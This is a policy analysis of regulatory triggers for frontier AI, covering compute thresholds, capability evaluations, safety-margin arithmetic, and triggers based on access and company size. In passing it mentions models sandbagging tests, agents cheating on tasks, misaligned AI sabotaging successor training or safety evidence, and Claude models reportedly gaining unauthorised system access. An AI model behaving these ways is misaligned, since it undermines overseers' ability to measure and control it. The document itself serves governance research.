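Compute gives an early but crude warning. Evaluations test the dangerous ability more directly, but they come later and tend to underestimate it. The errors don't cancel out when a regulator uses both, because the most persistent errors in each measure lead to missed triggers.

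In a first-pass ranking, Heim and Koessler rated compute "medium" and evaluations "medium to high" for correlation with risk. For resistance to gaming, they rated compute "high" and evaluations "low to medium". They made these ratings in 2024, before reasoning models weakened the link between compute and capability, so they would probably have less reason to favour compute now.

### Calculating a safety margin

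A safety margin is the distance between the dangerous level of an ability and the lower level at which the trigger fires. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice must quantify this margin. According to Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, it must reflect gaps in the developer's evaluations and the risk that its safeguards fail.

For a trigger that uses time horizons, it is convenient to count the margin in doublings, because the errors multiply. If a model can do tasks twice as long as its score suggests, and later work doubles that again, it ends up at four times its score. The calculation is:

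trigger = dangerous level ÷ 2^(e + g + m + L ÷ d)

Here e, g and m are the allowances, in doublings, for a single model's elicitation gap, later gains and measurement error. L is the lead time the developer needs for its research, and d is the time the best models' time horizons take to double, so L ÷ d covers the growth from one model to the next during that research.

The following example assumes, for illustration, that a time horizon of 32 hours is dangerous, which nobody has established, and that the research takes 12 months.

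| Allowance | Doublings | Trigger after subtracting it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 32 hours |
| Elicitation gap | 1 | 16 hours |
| Later gains | 1 | 8 hours |
| Measurement error | 1.2 | 3.5 hours |
| Growth in 12 months, at four months per doubling | 3 | 26 minutes |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a time horizon of 60 minutes, so it had already passed the 26-minute trigger. On these assumptions, a developer would have had to start the research before that model came out to finish in time.

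Only the measurement error and the doubling time come from data. The upper end of METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was about 2.3 times the central estimate, or 1.2 doublings. The allowances of one doubling each for elicitation and later gains are round numbers, and the one for elicitation may be too small. In AISI's hacking tests, a larger token budget lengthened the time horizon from about 2 hours to about 14, or 2.8 doublings. One doubling is more plausible for evaluators who already use large budgets. METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt and found only a modest benefit beyond 5 million.

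The pace of progress and the lead time change the result more. At METR's long-run doubling time of 196 days, the trigger would be about 57 minutes, and at its fastest estimate of 89 days, it would be about 12 minutes. If the doubling time were four months but the research took two years, the trigger would fall to about 3 minutes.

A low trigger is easier to test. METR's current tasks could not show whether a model had reached 32 hours, but 3.5 hours is well within their range.

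Compute thresholds need a margin too. Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators could add a buffer of about an order of magnitude for future post-training improvements. Reasoning training alone might have used up a buffer of that size, since Epoch AI's central estimate of its effect was also about tenfold. A buffer for post-training also leaves no time for research.

### A margin in practice

METR worked out a margin for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by projecting how capable OpenAI's models might become over the next six months. It resampled its data many times, each time estimating the model's time horizon and the rate at which OpenAI's models had been improving, then extending the trend. It also allowed for OpenAI having had an equally capable model in-house before the release. It then took the 97.5th percentile of the projections, which was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. That is about five times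 the model's measured time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, or 2.3 doublings.

METR believed that most ways of making this projection would give less than 20 hours. It thought that level was still too low for AI to pose either of the two dangers it was examining: making AI researchers more than ten times as fast, and acquiring and defending the resources to survive without people.

This margin covers measurement error and growth, but it has no separate allowance for poor elicitation. Instead, METR looked for signs of a large error. The time horizon rose to 3 hours 28 minutes when METR left out seven faulty tasks, and to 3 hours 50 minutes when it counted cheating as success. Each increase was about half a doubling or less. OpenAI's own Codex harness appeared to do worse than METR's. METR also relied on OpenAI's assurance that it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically,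 and did not verify this.

If METR had added a full doubling for elicitation, its projection would have been 26 hours 50 minutes, above the 20 hours it had judged safe. But METR also had reason to think its figures were too high, because it has found that AI agents usually do worse in real settings than on its tasks. Agents that could solve many hour-long programming tasks made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. This difference may be large enough to offset the missing allowance for elicitation, but a regulator could not count on it lasting as models become more reliable.

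The projection also shows how quickly a margin can run out. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a time horizon of about 12 hours, close to the worst case projected for April. The comparison is inexact because the model came from a different company and METR had revised its set of tasks in the meantime.

### Whether the margin is too wide

Adding three unfavourable allowances overstates the margin if the worst cases rarely occur together. If the errors were independent and as likely to raise the estimate as to lower it, the usual method would be to square the allowances, add them and take the square root. This gives √(1² + 1² + 1.2²), or about 1.85 doublings instead of 3.2. The trigger would then be nearly 9 hours before allowing for the lead time and 66 minutes after allowing for it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have been just below the 66-minute trigger.

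That method makes the margin too narrow, because poor elicitation nearly always lowers a score and later work nearly always adds ability. Treating part of each allowance as expected and only the rest as uncertain is more realistic. If we expect half a doubling from elicitation and half from later gains, the total is 1 + √(0.5² + 0.5² + 1.2²), or about 2.4 doublings. This puts the trigger at about 6 hours before allowing for the lead time and 46 minutes after allowing for it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have passed the 46-minute trigger.

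Some gains also fall under both allowances, so a regulator who adds both in full counts those gains twice. This happens, for example, when evaluators miss a good harness and a user finds it a month later. However, the errors may not be independent, because a developer that rushes its tests is likely to have both poor prompts and noisy scores.

At four months per doubling, the widest of these margins makes the trigger fire only about five months earlier than the narrowest. In the example, the research takes 12 months, so a regulator would learn more by finding out how long it actually takes than by refining the statistics.

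A more serious objection is that a margin this wide removes the distinction between tiers. Suppose a standard has three tiers, for dangers that begin at 2, 8 and 32 hours. A margin of 6.2 doublings lowers the triggers to about 1.6, 6.5 and 26 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had passed all of them by early 2025, so every more capable model since then would be in the top tier.

Heim and Koessler argue that, other things being equal, stricter requirements should have higher thresholds, so that fewer developers have to meet them. An understanding requirement is strict, which is a reason to set its trigger high, but it also takes a long time to meet, which is a reason to set it low. A regulator could therefore split the requirement, so that the developer in the example would have to start its research at 26 minutes and present the results at 3.5 hours. The tiers could then differ in the standard of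 explanation required at the later point.

Splitting the requirement also makes false alarms less harmful. If none of the allowances for error turned out to be necessary, the developer would have begun its research about 25 months before the danger arrived instead of 12. It would have spent money early, but it would not have held back a harmless model for all that time.

### Compute as a filter, then evaluations

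The most common way to combine the triggers is to test only the models that exceed a compute threshold, and to use the results to determine what else the developer has to do. Heim and Koessler recommend this, and compare it with the US Environmental Protection Agency's practice of checking a contaminant's concentration before carrying out a full risk assessment. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, likewise treats a compute threshold as a filter that leads to further scrutiny.

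Some invented numbers illustrate the trade-off. Of 100 models, 10 are dangerous. The compute threshold covers 9 of the dangerous models and 45 of the 90 harmless ones. The tests flag 80% of dangerous models and 20% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent of the threshold's errors.

| When the requirement applies | Dangerous models caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Compute alone is over the threshold | 9 | 45 |
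| Tests alone flag the model | 8 | 18 |
| Compute is over the threshold and tests flag the model | 7.2 | 9 |
| Either one is enough | 9.8 | 54 |

The filter removes most of the false alarms that compute alone would cause, and evaluators have 46 fewer models to test. But it misses a larger number of dangerous models than either measure alone, because it catches a model only if both measures flag it. Small distilled models fall below the compute threshold and are never tested, and large models may still score too low on the tests.

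The filter can also miss models fine-tuned with little compute. Under SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, a fine-tuned version of a covered model would have become a new covered model only if the fine-tuning used more than 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times the EU's threshold for a whole model. The bill treated smaller modifications as derivatives of the original.

Developers above the threshold pay for tests that find nothing. The people who drafted the safety chapter of the EU's code assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties, according to Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) reports that the EU threshold covered every frontier model in July 2025. But training runs large enough to cross it are becoming cheaper, so many more companies will be able to afford one.

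Evaluations can also help keep the filter up to date. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) opposes using tests of dangerous abilities as the main trigger, because such tests cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of. It proposes keeping compute as the trigger and adjusting the threshold with tests of general ability. For example, if a new model trained with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP matched one trained with 10²⁵, the regulator could lower the threshold to 4 × 10²⁴.

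This would correct for drift as it happens, without relying on a forecast of algorithmic progress. Poor elicitation should be less of a problem than in tests of dangerous abilities, since developers want high scores on tests of general abilities. Al Ramiah and colleagues still want a substantial safety margin because evaluations are imprecise. But a margin lowers the threshold, so it covers more small developers. A false alarm would do them serious harm, because the plan bans any training run that crosses the threshold.

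### Early triggers for lighter duties

A trigger can fire early without much harm if the duty is light. In 2023 Anthropic used a model's ability to replicate and adapt autonomously as a trigger for stronger safeguards. A year later it concluded that this ability, at the level it had chosen, did not call for those safeguards. It lightened the duty instead of raising the threshold, which became a "checkpoint" that prompts more evaluation and faster preparation.

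For an understanding requirement, the light duty could be to save copies of the model during training and start the research. This gives the developer the lead time it needs and makes gradual growth in capability less of a problem, because nobody has to identify the exact moment a model becomes dangerous. The early trigger can also use a simple measure, such as planned compute.

But the full requirement still needs its own trigger, and an evaluation used for that trigger can still underestimate a model's capability. A developer that has met the light duty may also argue that it has done enough. False alarms place a small burden on each of many developers, mostly for models that never become dangerous.

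False alarms burden developers less when the duty is light. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals for AI treaties, several of which combine very low thresholds with severe rules. Tolga Bilge's proposal would allow only an international laboratory to develop models above 10²³ FLOP, which costs about $70,000 at Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, and would ban developing any above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would begin regulation at 10²¹ FLOP, about $700 at the same prices. With thresholds that low, many of the false alarms would fall on universities and hobbyists.

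### The stricter tier by default

A rule could instead place every model above a compute threshold in the stricter tier unless the developer shows it doesn't belong there. In their review, Scholefield and colleagues describe a disagreement over who should bear this burden of proof. Miotti and Wasil want developers to provide "affirmative evidence of safety". Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to prove that a model is dangerous. He recommends first identifying evidence that would convince them, such as a randomised trial of whether AI helps non-experts make biological weapons, and then designing practical tests based on it.

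The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is noisy. The trial by Hong and colleagues was much like the one Righetti had in mind, but its result was too imprecise to settle the question. That result would leave the models in the lower tier if the regulator had to prove danger, but in the stricter tier if the developer had to prove safety.

A strict default prevents many of the missed triggers that doubtful evidence would cause. It also gives developers a reason to produce better evidence, since only good evidence can release them from the requirements. But developers still have an incentive to test weakly, because they benefit from a low score. A sandbagging model would also produce the low score its developer needs. Outside evaluators would therefore have to run the tests, after training the model on correct demonstrations where these exist.

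The rule also has to let models leave the stricter tier. Tests cannot prove that a model lacks an ability, so a regulator that demanded proof would keep every model in that tier. A safety margin is a more practical standard. In the example, a model could leave the tier if it scored below 3.5 hours, because its score would still be under the dangerous level after adding the allowances for error. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would qualify at 2 hours 42 minutes, though not if METR counted cheating as success. Claude Opus 4.5, at about 5 hours, would not qualify.

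Under this design, even developers of harmless models have to assemble evidence and wait for a decision, which would be hardest for small companies. A company that accepts this burden voluntarily may lose business to rivals that don't. Anthropic therefore makes one of its commitments depend on its competitors. If it is about to develop a model over its automated-R&D threshold and has clear evidence that no other developer will do so soon, it promises to delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. This condition limits how much a false alarm can hurt the company, but it also removes the protection when competitors are close.

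### Triggers based on use and access

A model can do more harm if people rely on it heavily and give it access to important systems. Anthropic's policy has a row for this, called "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings". It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have both extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the systems could commit sabotage that greatly and irreversibly raises the chance of a later catastrophe.

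Anthropic expects this to apply first inside AI companies, where a model might interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about its own safety. It might later apply in governments. Anthropic recommends that a developer in this position make a strong argument that its systems will not carry out such sabotage.

Access is easier to observe than ability. A developer can list which systems a model can change and which decisions people leave to it, and underperforming on a test would not conceal these permissions. Anthropic uses a trigger of this kind for its risk reports, which must cover any internal model it is deploying for large-scale, fully autonomous research, whatever the model's test scores.

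This design suits an understanding requirement because it largely solves the lead-time problem. Training determines when a capability appears, but the developer decides when to grant access, so it can finish explaining a model before letting that model work on its successor. If the trigger is a false alarm, staff or customers wait for access they could safely have had, but they can use the model for other work in the meantime.

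The approach has weaknesses too. Anthropic's row still includes a moderate capacity for subterfuge, so someone has to judge the model's abilities, though the bar is low. Access, like capability, can grow in small steps. Developers may also be wrong about what a model can access. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The trigger also offers little protection if someone steals a model and gives it whatever access they like.

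A simpler version counts users. The EU's Digital Services Act applies special duties to online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the AI Act lists 10,000 registered business users as one sign of a model's reach. Heim and Koessler note that the number of users is related to the risk of accidents and, to some extent, misuse. It may be a poor guide to misaligned aims or to harm before release, which are the main risks an understanding requirement is meant to address. A trigger based on users would miss a dangerous research model with a hundred users inside one company and would cover a popular but harmless chatbot.

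### Requirements that rise continuously

Another way to avoid choosing a single threshold is to make the requirement gradually stricter as measured capability rises. Suppose a developer must provide one unit of explanation for each doubling of a model's time horizon above 30 minutes. For a model with a true time horizon of 4 hours, the developer should provide three units. If poor elicitation halves the measured time horizon to 2 hours, the developer must still provide two. With a single threshold at 3 hours, the same error would exempt the developer completely.

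Small errors therefore have small consequences, and a developer gains little by keeping a model just below a given level. False alarms also do less harm, because a score that is slightly too high adds only a little work. Many developers share the work, and the most capable models require the most of it.

A continuous scale does not correct an error that affects every score. If evaluators underestimate all models by two doublings, every developer falls two units of understanding short. The scale also requires measuring understanding in units, which nobody yet knows how to do. A regulator could measure effort instead. Anthropic once planned to use 1% of compute for elicitation, and a similar rule could reserve a share for interpretability. For a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, 1% would be 10²⁴ FLOP. Outsiders could check such a figure, but a developer might use that much compute and learn very little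 about its model.

Anthropic describes a looser version in its recommendations for high-stakes settings. The developer's argument can be fairly simple at first and rely mostly on what its models cannot do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the developer will probably also have to point to restrictions, monitoring and evidence that the models are not inclined to deceive or sabotage. This approach avoids artificial units, but it sets no fixed point at which a developer must stop, and someone has to judge at every point whether the argument is strong enough.

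### Triggers based on company size or spending

A regulator can also choose which companies to cover before looking at their models. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (July 2025) suggested limiting rules to the largest developers, with example thresholds of around $100 million in annual revenue or around $1 billion in annual research and development or capital spending. Anthropic wanted regulators to review these figures periodically.

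A later proposal, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, combines company size with compute. The rules would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, by companies that have more than $500 million in AI-related revenue or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. Those companies would have to protect their models from theft, test them, publish the results and submit to independent evaluation. The government could block or deter dangerous releases. The revenue threshold is five times the one in the earlier example, so the second proposal would leave out some medium-sized companies that the first would have covered.

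Auditors already check companies' revenue and spending, and a model's test performance cannot affect either figure. This makes a company-based trigger predictable, and it suits dangers that come from a whole research programme, such as automated AI research. Its false alarms are large companies whose models are harmless. These companies can usually afford the work, and startups and universities have no compliance costs.

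This design can also miss dangerous models because it exempts small companies. Revenue does not indicate what a model can do, and a small company can fine-tune a capable downloaded model. Falling computing prices widen the gap. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every 2.1 years for machine learning chips, so a fixed spending limit allows more training each year.

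A trigger that requires both high compute and a large company exempts small companies, even if they train very large models. At 2024 prices, the final training run for a model of 10²⁶ FLOP cost about $70 million in computing. A well-funded startup with little revenue could spend that much, plus several times more on salaries and experiments, and still stay below both of Anthropic's financial limits. It would have no duties under the proposal, even though its model used ten times the compute threshold.
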